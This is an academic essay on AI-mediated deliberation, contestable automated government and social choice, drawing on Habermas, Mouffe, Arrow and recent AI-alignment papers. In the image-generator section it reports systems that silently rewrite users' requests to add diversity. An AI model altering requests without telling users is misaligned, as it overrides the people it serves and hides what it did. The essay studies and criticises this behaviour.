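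In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can help deliberation but fears that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into the machine. Habermas's distinction between consensus and compromise clarifies the worry about agreement. The ranking measures how many people accept a statement and how it compares with others, but not whether they accept it for the same reasons. One parent may endorse "a fair chance" because a fellow parent's argument convinced her, while another may endorse it because he thinks it commits him to nothing. The system counts both as agreement, so we cannot infer from its success whether a group has reached a consensus, a compromise or neither.

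The simulated election could also treat participants unequally. Tessler's team acknowledges that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, in which case their simulated votes would more often be wrong. These people would later rank statements themselves, but only those that had survived the simulated election. The team suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

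### Agonistic objections

An agonist would first object to the agenda. A language model wrote the experiment's questions from 175 examples that the researchers supplied, and Palomo Hernández notes that these included whether people should read horoscopes and whether to raise corporate taxes "further", which suggests that the taxes have already gone up. He argues that a model which extends a list of familiar controversies will miss matters that everyone now takes for granted, which Laclau and Mouffe would call sedimented choices. He concedes, though, that the questions are separate from the machine and that a group could bring its own.

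The absence of parties, unions and movements is a more basic feature of the design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises an argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that treating technology as the solution to democracy's problems depoliticises democracy and removes the organisations that stand between citizens and government. Deliberative democrats can share part of this concern, because Habermas also relies on a wider public sphere. But for an agonist these organisations matter most, because people become a political "us" through them.

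Tessler's team imagines enlarging the system to seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. The people living beside the river might make up a tenth of the residents. If the organisers spread them evenly, each sits with nine people who may want the dam, and can easily lose every simulated election. If they sit together, they fill ten tables, and a statement of their own reaches the last round as one of ten. Only sitting together gives them a common position to defend. A deliberative democrat may still prefer the mixed tables, because each side has to hear the other and because like-minded groups can talk themselves into more extreme views.

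The study also never asked whether participants came to respect the people they disagreed with, which is what Mouffe would most want to know. Henrik Skaug Sætra criticizes this omission in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. The team's later paper partly addresses it with surveys in which participants often reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their own. But people can learn what their opponents think without accepting their right to win, and that acceptance is what makes an opponent an adversary rather than an enemy.

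### Common ground or acceptable wording?

Sætra also asks whether the machine finds only a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. All five parents might sign the winning statement, for example, because supporters of family choice could take a "fair chance" to mean an equal right to apply anywhere, while supporters of social mix could take it to mean reserved places for poorer children. The phrase would then work like one of Laclau's empty signifiers. When the city had to choose between plan A and plan B, the parents would split as before.

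Researchers could test for this by asking everyone who endorses a statement to apply it to particular cases. If people who started on opposite sides now choose the same plan more often, they have found some common ground, but if they still split along the old lines, the wording has hidden the conflict between them.

The 2024 experiment came fairly close to this test because it recorded people's positions on the underlying question before and after mediation, separately from their opinion of the statement. Those positions converged, so people agreed on more than the wording. But more than 60% of groups were still not unanimous after mediation, although the statements won broad support. Many people therefore probably endorsed the same statement as someone who still disagreed with them about the policy.

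The survey answers suggest the same. Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of cases, and in 66.6% they chose the group's statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. These figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least about a quarter of cases, participants reported no change but still thought the group's statement expressed their view better than their own words had. This may be because the machine writes well or because its statements are loose enough for people on both sides to see their own views in them, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

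Agonists should take seriously Tessler and colleagues' reply that people can find "common ground" without sharing beliefs, by agreeing on a description of their dispute in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They cite Mouffe on the value of recognising legitimate differences. The parents' statement might then read: "We agree that every popular school should keep some places for poorer children. We disagree about whether family choice should weigh 0.5 or 0.7." The parents could sign this without giving anything up, and they would all know what the next vote was about. Tessler and colleagues first published this defence in August 2025, before Palomo Hernández's article came out, but it answers his claim that a mediator of this kind has failed if it produces no agreement.

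A machine built to win approval might not write such statements. In the simulated election, the statement setting out the disagreement would compete with "a fair chance of a good school near home", and people may well rank the friendlier one higher. The team itself warns that maximising endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements with little substance.

Zaghouani's design, which has not yet been implemented, is meant to prevent this. Every candidate statement would have to include at least one criticism from a minority and a "tension" line naming the conflicts of value that remain. The system would score candidates on predicted endorsement, coverage of the different clusters of opinion and representation of minorities, and would deduct points for leaving out important criticisms. Somebody has to choose the weights for these four measures, so the dispute over *w* arises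 again in the mediator's design. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights beforehand. These weights matter less than an administrator's, because the participants can still reject the text.

They keep that protection only while the text remains a proposal, as Tessler's team intends. If the parents take their map of the disagreement into a vote on *w*, the mediator has helped two camps of adversaries see what they disagree about. But suppose the education department adopts "a fair chance of a good school near home" as the will of the parents, decides that it means a weight of 0.5 and programs the admissions system accordingly. The parents would then have an AI administrator with an objective that none of them had chosen, although they had all endorsed the statement it was based on.

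## The case for building contest into automated government

The New York parents would have less to fear from that admissions system if they could challenge its weight of 0.5 and get it changed. Researchers on "contestable AI" want to build this ability into automated government from the start. They accept that computers will make public decisions but think automation can leave room for conflict. Many of them take their idea of productive conflict from Mouffe and apply it to software themselves. A complaints form alone would not satisfy them, because it lets people object without obliging anyone to change anything.

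### Objects built to provoke an argument

The American design scholar Carl DiSalvo brought agonism into design with *Adversarial Design* (2012). He separates design for politics, such as a clearer ballot paper, from political design, which brings a conflict into the open. Crawford (2016) points out in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* that Mouffe uses "adversary" for people, whereas DiSalvo uses "adversarial" for designed things. DiSalvo describes three tactics.

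Designers can reveal hegemony by showing people the workings of a power they take for granted. They Rule, a website by the artist Josh On, let visitors map the directors who sat on the boards of several large American companies at once. A visitor who had thought of two companies as separate could see that the same person helped to run both.

Designers can also "reconfigure the remainder", which means bringing back what the usual design leaves out. For example, engineers tend to assume that people will operate machines calmly, by pressing buttons, but Kelly Dobson's Blendie is a kitchen blender that runs only when its user growls at it and speeds up as the growl rises.

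The last tactic, articulating collectives, links people and things so that they share a problem. Natural Fuse, from the designer Usman Haque's studio, connected house plants and electrical appliances in different homes. Together, the plants could offset a limited amount of carbon. A user who switched an appliance to "selfish" got power regardless of that limit, but might kill a stranger's plant.

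These objects can start an argument but cannot make anyone act on it. For example, the directors shown in They Rule kept their seats. The same tactics can also be used with an AI administrator. For the dam, a designer could show who gains when officials price the river at market rates, give the believer a way to record that the river is sacred, and put the households along its banks in touch with each other. Whether the dam goes ahead would still depend on who has the authority to stop it.

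### Algorithms as places of conflict

Crawford doubts that an algorithm can be agonistic on its own. A ranking algorithm picks winners and hides how it chooses them. But people constantly fight over what it ranks, and she thinks researchers should study the whole setting, including these disputes. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, users of the discussion site Reddit voted to the top a theory that falsely identified a missing student as one of the bombers. The ranking made it look as if users agreed, although many people in the same discussion were calling the theory a witch hunt.

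She suggests copying Wikipedia's "talk" pages, which keep the arguments behind each change visible even after somebody deletes the text. A benefits agency could do this for its formula, so that claimants could see, for example, that an official had proposed a change in March and why a colleague had objected.

Crawford also counts trolls and hackers among the key players in an agonistic system. In 2009 members of the forum 4chan rigged *Time* magazine's online poll of influential people, so that their founder won and the initials of the top names spelled out a joke. Mouffe's theory gives little reason to welcome this, since ballot stuffing denies other people an equal right to take part.

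In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argued for "agonistic machine learning". She started from the claim that something about every person is incomputable, so no model captures a person completely. Whoever builds a learning system chooses the data, the outcome to predict and the errors to tolerate, and other choices would give a different picture of the same person. Hildebrandt wants the people affected to take part in these choices. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) summarizes her proposal as letting individuals demand to be computed in another way, or refuse to be computed at all.

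If a delivery driver's income varies from month to month, a model that uses her best month may classify her as earning too much for housing benefit, while one that uses her average over a year would classify her as eligible. If a claimants' union could run the second model on her records, she would have evidence beyond her own word to challenge the first result. Her right to refuse both models and have a human caseworker decide is much less useful if she has to wait four months for one.

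### An image generator that disagrees with its users

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, tested an agonistic tool on real users. They had in mind the trouble Google ran into in early 2024, when its Gemini model added racial diversity to pictures without being asked and produced non-white Nazi soldiers. They built four versions of an image generator:

- The baseline drew what the user typed.
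- The "diverse" version silently rewrote the request to vary people's descent and gender.
- The "reformulative" version offered more detailed wordings for the user to choose from.
- The "agonistic" version searched Wikipedia for pages related to the request and picked out the most disputed, judged by the number of edits per editor. It then offered interpretations that challenged what an average person might picture, each with a source and a reason. The user had to choose one before getting any images.

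Twenty-nine students at one American university each spent about an hour making a collage of ten images on a subject such as "a gun owner" or "World War II". They started with the baseline version, then used the other three in varying order to improve the collage, thinking aloud throughout. The researchers asked the students how much each version had made them rethink their mental picture of the subject, and classified the reason the students gave for each image they added.

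The agonistic version scored highest for rethinking. The share of added images that participants already had in mind was 98% with the baseline, 95% with the diverse version, 90% with the reformulative one and 67% with the agonistic one. One participant asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, received a suggestion based on Haiti's, and realised that they had assumed the American one. With the silent corrections, participants felt less in control than with the baseline and cited diversity slightly less often as a reason for adding an image.

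The sample was small, everyone saw the baseline first, and the two lead researchers conducted and classified the interviews themselves. Still, the gap between 90% and 67% is large, and the reformulative version is a fair comparison because it also made people read and choose. The study is decent evidence that people respond better to a challenge when they can see it and reject it, which may matter for an agency that makes its formula fairer without announcing it.

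The study is much weaker evidence about government. Each student chose pictures for a private collage, so nobody had to live with anybody else's choice, whereas a benefits rule binds even the people who voted against it. The researchers measured reflection, which Habermas wants as much as Mouffe does, but did not ask whether participants came to accept an opponent's right to win. The software also selected which controversies to show, so a dispute that few people had fought over on Wikipedia had little chance of appearing.

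### The agonistic arena in Amsterdam

In a case closer to government, Amsterdam uses camera cars to scan number plates and find drivers who have not paid for parking. A person checks the photographs before the city issues a fine. The driver can see the photographs online and appeal within six weeks.

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) made a short film about an imaginary version of these cars that looks for rubbish in the street and that residents can contest. They showed it to 17 of the city's civil servants and interviewed them. From the interviews they drew up five "loops" through which conflict could change an automated system. In the first three, citizens appeal against individual decisions, help develop the software, and help make the policy behind it. The other two look for patterns across all the appeals, one to inform the developers and the other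 to inform the policymakers. All five supplement ordinary elections.

A year later, Alfrink's team named the idea behind this work the Agonistic Arena. In this metaphor, public AI is an arena whose main defect is that the people it affects have too few chances to confront those who run it. The proposed remedy is to keep both its rules and its decisions open to dispute. The team explained the metaphor to 18 professional designers, gave them a diagram of the loops, and asked them to redesign a system that scored reports of illegal holiday lets in Amsterdam.

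The designers produced ten concepts. Seven gave people at least some way to contest a decision about themselves. Only two gave citizens any part in making policy, and neither developed the idea far. Two concepts, one of which also gave citizens a part in policymaking, proposed an annual assessment with a risk score for every resident. Alfrink and colleagues see a rival metaphor in these proposals, the Sovereign, a benevolent machine that coordinates everyone towards a common good fixed in advance.

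The designers had less than an hour to sketch, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do with more time. But they had the metaphor and the diagram, and most still thought first of the person with a complaint. If designers asked to build for conflict tend to produce an appeals procedure, agencies under pressure to save money are unlikely to go further without being asked.

### A benefits system at four levels of challenge

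Suppose 10,000 people claim housing benefit and 200 of them are not entitled to it. An AI administrator gives each claim a risk score and suspends payment if the score is above a cut-off. It can choose between two cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Suspended, not entitled | Suspended, but entitled | Paid, but not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 | 160 | 50 |
| Lenient | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The system picks the cut-off with the lower loss,

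*L* = *U* + *kE*

where *U* is the number of people it pays who are not entitled, *E* is the number of entitled people it suspends, and *k* is how much the second mistake counts compared with the first. If *k* is 0.4, the strict cut-off wins by 114 to 124. If *k* is 1, the lenient one wins by 160 to 210. The order turns over at 0.5.

People can object to a decision, to the cut-off, to *k*, or to having such a system. A contestable design would need something like the following at each level.

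| Challenge to | Who may object | What they must see | Who decides | What forces a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single decision | The claimant or someone acting for her | The data, the reason and the part the system played | An official with power to overrule it, then a court | Payment resumes if the agency misses a deadline |
| The rule | Any claimant, and organisations of claimants | Error rates under this cut-off and others, for different groups | A tribunal independent of the agency | A ruling that covers everyone in the same position |
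| The objective | Any citizen or party | The results under other values of *k*, and what the formula leaves out | The elected legislature | A vote that the agency must put into code by a fixed date |
| The system's existence | Any citizen, claimant or not | How it compares with caseworkers or with a different kind of benefit | The legislature or a referendum | Permission that lapses unless the legislature renews it |

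**The single decision.** The delivery driver can challenge the system's part in her suspension only if she knows it played one. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules for North Carolina's own AI systems, using interviews and 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that instruction says it creates no enforceable right. Applicants for public assistance can already appeal to a county hearing, a state hearing and then a court, but those who don't know that AI was involved have little reason to raise it there.

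Appeals can also succeed without correcting much. In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department reported that patients and providers had appealed against only 1% of refusals by private Medicare insurers between 2014 and 2016, and that the insurers had reversed 75% of the refusals appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this does not show that three quarters of all the refusals were wrong, and computers did not make all of them. But the same could easily happen with the strict cut-off. If 40 of the 160 entitled people appeal against it and all 40 win, the other 120 still have no money for rent.

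Those 120 need somebody to challenge the cut-off rule itself. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue for ways to contest decisions collectively, to guard against arbitrary and exclusionary ones. The two sides in such a dispute may well agree about the facts. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, while defendants care about how often it wrongly marks people as dangerous. Shen and colleagues recommend bringing such competing interests into the open before anybody looks for a "right" measure.

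Amsterdam's civil servants were wary of changing a rule automatically when enough people complain, because of what they call reporting inequality. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poor ones and get better service as a result. A benefits rule that changed in response to complaints would likewise favour claimants with time, confidence and good Dutch. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of suspensions, including those of people who never objected.

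An audit is of limited use if nobody has to act on it. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study of New York City's compulsory bias audits, which found that the audits established compliance with a procedure but left other mechanisms to correct any problems. They also cite a review of 45 federal requirements on AI, in which fewer than 40% could be verified as implemented from public records.

**The objective.** Agencies may have their own preferences about *k*. Raso (2024), drawing on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, warns in *Responsible AI* that governments present digital systems as a neutral way to "optimize" administration, when the systems leave agencies wide latitude to pursue goals such as lower costs. An agency that cared only about money paid out by mistake would set *k* at zero. It could then suspend 160 entitled people while publishing excellent figures and hearing every appeal fairly.

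Citizens have challenged objectives of this kind. *Agonistic Arrangements* describes environmental justice advisers in California who wanted climate policy to put just outcomes first. The state's air regulator based its discussions with them on modelling software that had a market-based approach built in. The advisers pointed this out in meeting after meeting, but winning an argument there would not by itself have changed the model.

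Winning an election may not change it either. The Amsterdam civil servants said that a new city government updates its policies, but that nobody routinely updates the software written for the old ones. Contracts with outside suppliers typically run for three years, and the city may have to wait for the next contract to impose new conditions. A party could therefore win on a promise to set *k* at 1 and govern with a system still running at 0.4. This administrative failing would defeat the purpose of letting voters choose the objective, which is why the table includes a fixed date.

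**The system's existence.** Someone may think the state should not treat poor people as suspects at all, and no value of *k* expresses that. Legislatures can act on such objections. Raso notes that San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, have banned police use of facial recognition. An individual's ability to refuse is less secure. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that the US federal government told its agencies in 2024 to let people opt out of some uses of AI, then removed the requirement in April 2025.

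Abolition also gets harder with time. Once an agency has dismissed its caseworkers, voting to switch the system off means stopping benefit payments until the agency can hire and train new ones. To keep abolition possible, a government has to keep employing people who can do the work, which costs some of the money that automation was supposed to save. A system's end may also have little to do with contest. Amsterdam never fully tried out its holiday-let system, because the pandemic intervened and new permit rules made other methods of enforcement easier.

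### Does a designed contest contain dissent?

An administrator that designs the contest also decides what people may contest. According to Alfrink and colleagues, scholars of public engagement with science similarly complain that inclusion often becomes an end in itself, shaped by those in power. Contestable AI is open to the same charge. Its advocates speak of using conflict for "continuous system improvement", and the diagram in the Amsterdam workshops shows a system becoming more legitimate as people contest it. A claimant who objects to being scored would be helping to improve the scoring. One of the designers wanted the city to stress that the process was "not really about us versus them", but for Mouffe politics requires an us and a them.

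Containment might work as it does in Laclau's account of the Chartists, who lost their common enemy once the state began to meet their separate needs. If the appeals desk restores the driver's payment within a week, she will probably never meet the other 159 people in her position. The better the desk works, the less likely they are to organise against the cut-off. But she also needs the money for rent, and it would be very hard to justify making her wait for the sake of a stronger movement.

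Gaikwad and colleagues also worry that a government may win trust by publishing lists of its AI systems and a plan for governing them before it gives anyone a binding way to challenge those systems. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk to test. North Carolina's plan includes dates that could be used to test it. The plan recommends disclosing the use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and, by December 2027, appointing staff who can escalate concerns.

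Designers can reasonably reply that somebody has to design every arena. English kings summoned early parliaments largely to get taxes approved, and the members gradually used them for their own purposes. What matters is whether the people inside an arena can change how it works. Crawford mentions the political theorist James Tully, who sees politics as a game whose players can amend the rules as they play. Alfrink's model includes both elections and participation in policymaking for this reason, and his team criticises cities for concentrating on individual appeals and on consultation about software.

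Outside groups can provide some of the means of contest, so the administrator does not have to build everything. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which kept workers from sharing information about the people who commissioned them. Two researchers built Turkopticon, a separate site where workers could expose bad employers and organise for better jobs. In Amsterdam, an outside service will contest a driver's parking fine free of charge. A law could require agencies to give such groups the data they need and could let them sue on behalf of claimants who never complained.

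This answers the objection in principle, though hardly any existing arrangement meets the standard. Gaikwad and colleagues report that most participation in AI stops at informing or consulting people. Participation of that kind does restrain dissent, whatever its designers intend. A benefits agency meets the standard if the claimants' union can put a question on the agenda that the agency would rather leave off.

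### Rival systems or an appeals desk

Mouffe asks for more than a fair hearing. In a passage that Crawford quotes, she writes that a pluralist democracy depends on "the possibility of choosing between real alternatives". Rival parties could provide these by offering rival systems. One party might set *k* at 1 and say openly that it would rather pay some people who do not qualify than cut off people who do. The other might set *k* at 0.4 in the name of fairness to taxpayers. The winner's system would run until the next election.

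A single permanent system with an appeals desk offers nothing comparable. The driver may get her payment back, but no number of successful appeals will change the 0.4 to 1. Rival systems therefore come closer to what Mouffe wants, provided they differ in their aims. If both parties used the same formula and promised only fewer errors, they would be what she calls competitors, and voters would be choosing only who runs the formula.

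Running two complete systems would be difficult, though. Only the governing party would have the claimants' records. Every change of government would bring new software faults, and people on housing benefit can't easily wait for them to be fixed. One of the Amsterdam civil servants said that moving a successful pilot into daily use can easily take three to five years, about as long as most governments last.

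A simpler arrangement would be for the parties to share one system and argue over its objective. An independent office could run the opposition's value of *k* on the same records, without acting on the results, and publish both sets of figures every month. The opposition could then say that the government had suspended payments to 100 more entitled people than the opposition would have. The government could answer that the opposition would have paid 50 more people who had no right to the money. Each side would be defending its own mistakes in public, which is closer to a fight between adversaries than most debates about benefits are.

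Even if rival parties shared the automated system, it would still favour the aims it can represent. A party that wanted to replace housing benefit with an unconditional payment to everybody would have no use for a risk score, so it would need the power to abolish the system. People would also need a way to appeal decisions under even the best arrangement of rival parties, because a driver whose payment stops cannot wait for an election and a small minority may lose every election.

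Rival objectives also need people to campaign for them. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on deliberation and on assemblies chosen by lot, and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Even if the independent office published results for every value of *k* from 0 to 10, voters would have a real alternative only if some party adopted one of those values, defended it to the people who would lose by it, and kept campaigning for it after a defeat.

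## Can disagreement about ends be settled by better reasoning or aggregation?

If better reasoning or a cleverer voting rule could find the right value of *k*, parties would have no reason to campaign over it. Four claims tend to run together in arguments that nothing could find it:

- People disagree about ends.
- They would still disagree if they knew all the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning.
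- No procedure can combine their values without breaking some condition of fairness.
- Any agreement they reach has to leave somebody or something outside.

Only the claim that agreement depends on excluding something is distinctively Mouffe's, and it does not follow from the others. People who will never agree could still toss a coin, split the difference or leave each other alone. According to Mouffe, liberals usually picture many values that nobody could adopt all at once but that would together form a harmonious whole, whereas she thinks some values can prevail only at the expense of others. Fossen (2008) argues in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism* that pluralism alone cannot support an agonistic account of politics, and that agonists also need a view of what contest is good for, such as freeing people from domination.

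### Arrow's theorem and the dam

The claim about procedures has a mathematical proof behind it. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of the options into one ranking for the group. Every ranking must compare each pair of options, and must be consistent, so that anyone who puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z. In their modern form, Arrow's conditions are:

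- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **Pareto.** If everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. Three voters might rank the plans for the river like this:

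| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| City dweller | Full dam | Smaller dam | No dam |
| Farmer | Smaller dam | No dam | Full dam |
| Villager by the river | No dam | Full dam | Smaller dam |

The villager wants the river left alone, but if she must lose it, she thinks the country should get plenty of electricity in return. The full dam beats the smaller one by two votes to one, the smaller dam beats no dam, and no dam beats the full dam. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result. For example, if the first vote is between the two dams, the full dam wins and then loses to no dam.

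Developers of AI models face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns from their choices to score any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. Among the three voters, the Borda count produces a three-way tie. If the engineers add a second, almost identical small dam to the options, the full dam moves ahead because it now beats two rivals and loses to one, even though no voter has changed their mind.

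Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to avoid breaking the circle arbitrarily. A "maximal lottery" picks a plan at random, with odds that no other lottery can beat in a majority comparison. Here it would give each plan a one-in-three chance. A chatbot with millions of users can vary its answers in those proportions, but a government deciding what to do with a single valley can carry out only one of the plans.

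Arrow's theorem does not establish Mouffe's claim about exclusion. If the only choice is between the full dam and no dam, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, but the city dweller still loses. If all three voters ranked the plans in the same order, their consensus would exclude none of them, and Arrow's theorem would still be true of voting rules in general.

The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Suppose the voters instead score each plan from 0 to 10, and a point means the same for everybody.

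| Voter | Full dam | Smaller dam | No dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| City dweller | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Farmer | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Villager by the river | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 17 |

The option of building no dam wins. If the city dweller gave the smaller dam 9, it would win with 19, even though everyone's rankings would stay the same. Harsanyi's theorem relies on this information about how strongly people prefer each option, which rankings leave out. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes the same approach to AI, with methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. It assumes that people's utilities depend on a fixed list of features, so these methods still couldn't take into account a villager's objection that the list omits what matters.

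Halpern and colleagues report that when each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two camps that care intensely. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart. An administrator trained on data with only one comparison per person could mistake a bitter dispute for indifference.

### Values without a common scale

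Adding up scores requires a common scale, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some of the most important values have none. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), he held that liberty, equality, loyalty and justice are all objectively important, that they often conflict, and that no higher value or shared measure can decide between them. A city that gives up some liberty for equality loses something valuable, even if it chooses well.

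Philosophers often test whether two options are equal in value by imagining a small improvement to one of them. Suppose an official thinks that saving the burial grounds is neither better nor worse than building a hospital. If the two were equal in value, adding ten beds would make the hospital better. If she still cannot rank them after hearing about the extra beds, they were not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent what she thinks of them.

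Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that if Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for conflicting values, so more data would not reveal them. Designers can have an AI system keep several objectives and drop every plan that does worse than another on all of them. But the system must still choose among the remaining plans, and it can do so only by weighting the objectives implicitly, picking arbitrarily or asking a human. Spizzirri objects to specifications that nobody can revise, but accepts that every government has to work with some specification.

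The argument is persuasive about hard cases but too sweeping as a general rule. People can compare things without a common unit. Hardly anyone, for example, would flood a village to save commuters one minute a day. Even if Berlin is right, an AI administrator could reject many plans before reaching a choice that reasoning could not settle.

AI researchers have mostly treated values as measurable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% never said what they meant by values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Since then more researchers have tried to make systems pluralistic, often by having them give a range of answers. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that this isn't enough if all the answers use the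 same categories. For example, a system could give the government five different estimates of what the burial grounds are worth, and none would express the view that the grounds have no price.

Incommensurability is still different from exclusion. Erman, in *Conflict and Universal Moral Theory*, points out that values conflict within people as well as between them. Someone choosing between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad may find that no reasoning settles it, yet she has no opponent and excludes nobody. The dam is a political question because some people would gain from it while others would lose their homes.

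### What deliberation changes

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but discussion can change them. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate with each other, overlooks this when it infers from the theorem that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair outcome.

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), distinguish agreement on a decision from "meta-consensus", which is agreement about the nature of the disagreement. Opponents may accept that each other's values are legitimate, that each other's factual beliefs are credible, or that they are all choosing from the same range of options. Meta-consensus can help settle a vote even when nobody gives way. Suppose discussion persuades the villager that the question is how much of the valley to flood. She still wants no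 dam, but she now ranks the smaller dam second and the full dam last. The smaller dam then beats both alternatives by two votes to one, which removes the circle even though all three voters have kept their first choice.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues looked for this effect in data from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire before and after discussing the issues in small groups with briefing papers and experts. They reported that people's rankings came closer to fitting a single shared dimension, especially on issues that had attracted little public attention. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase. These results are the best evidence that deliberation tends to clarify what a conflict is about without resolving it.

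Some polls have found much larger changes of position. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a poll called America in One Room. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Changes of this size count against the view that reasons hardly affect political positions. But these were positions on policies, and the Democrats may only have learned what the bonds would cost. To find out whether ends had changed, the pollsters would have had to ask, for instance, how much inequality at birth people would tolerate for a given saving in tax.

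Deliberative democrats can accept all this. Like Habermas, Vidiella (2013) expects many discussions to end in a vote. In *Democracia*, she thinks the losers will accept the result more readily after a reasoned debate.

An agonist can welcome meta-consensus too, since it resembles Mouffe's conflictual consensus, but would ask how the villager came to see the question as one of quantity. For someone who holds the river sacred, flooding half as much of the valley is not half as bad. The agreement that ended the circle was therefore already a victory for people who measure the loss in hectares. Dryzek and Niemeyer's other kinds of meta-consensus offer some protection here, because opponents who accept the villager's values as legitimate would have to admit that the new question leaves those values out.

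### Would better reasoners agree?

If an AI reasoned far better than any human, it could remove much of what people now fight about. It could correct mistaken forecasts and find plans that nobody had thought of, perhaps a mix of solar power and storage that supplied the city without touching the valley. Some disputes that look like clashes of values would turn out to have arisen because the available options were bad, though nobody knows how much of politics consists of such disputes.

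Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) note in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that facts cannot resolve a disagreement that is partly about which facts matter. A city and a village could accept the same forecast of electricity prices and still disagree about whether prices should count in a decision about a burial ground.

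Moral realists, who believe that moral questions have answers independent of what anybody thinks, may expect ends to converge as well. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people who knew the relevant facts, reflected carefully and were free from distorting influences would come to similar views about what matters. He accepted that deep disagreement under those conditions would count against his position. Realists can cite slavery, which able thinkers defended for two thousand years and hardly anyone defends now. Mouffe's followers would reply that slaves and abolitionists had to fight for that change, but both sides can be right, since people often listen to a good argument only when somebody forces them to.

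Realism does not guarantee convergence, however. Berlin thought values were objective, but on his view a perfect reasoner would discover that liberty and equality have no correct ranking. Convergence does not require realism either, because people with similar bodies and needs might end up wanting similar things even if there were no moral facts. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but respondents divided almost evenly between three families of ethical theory, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. Their disagreement is only weak evidence against convergence, since philosophers build careers on disagreeing and have not worked in anything like ideal conditions.

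Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. If so, greater intelligence alone would not lead an administrator to better ends. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, but only where those wishes agreed. The proposal is modest in that the AI would do little if the wishes agreed on little. But its designers would have to decide which changes merely give a person more knowledge and which turn her into somebody else, and rival camps would probably decide that differently.

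Current AI systems are not even consistent in their own moral judgments. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models three dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's permission. Rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant shifted how often a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three dilemmas. Later models may well be more consistent, though they could still be wrong. For now, a government that let such a system choose *w* might get a different answer by rephrasing the question.

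### Do adversaries already deliberate?

Some deliberative democrats argue that agonists depend on reasoning even if people never agree on ends. Erman argues in *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?* (2009) that people cannot be in conflict unless they share some idea of what the conflict is about, and that they form this idea by giving and judging reasons. If so, adversaries must deliberate before they can recognise each other as adversaries.

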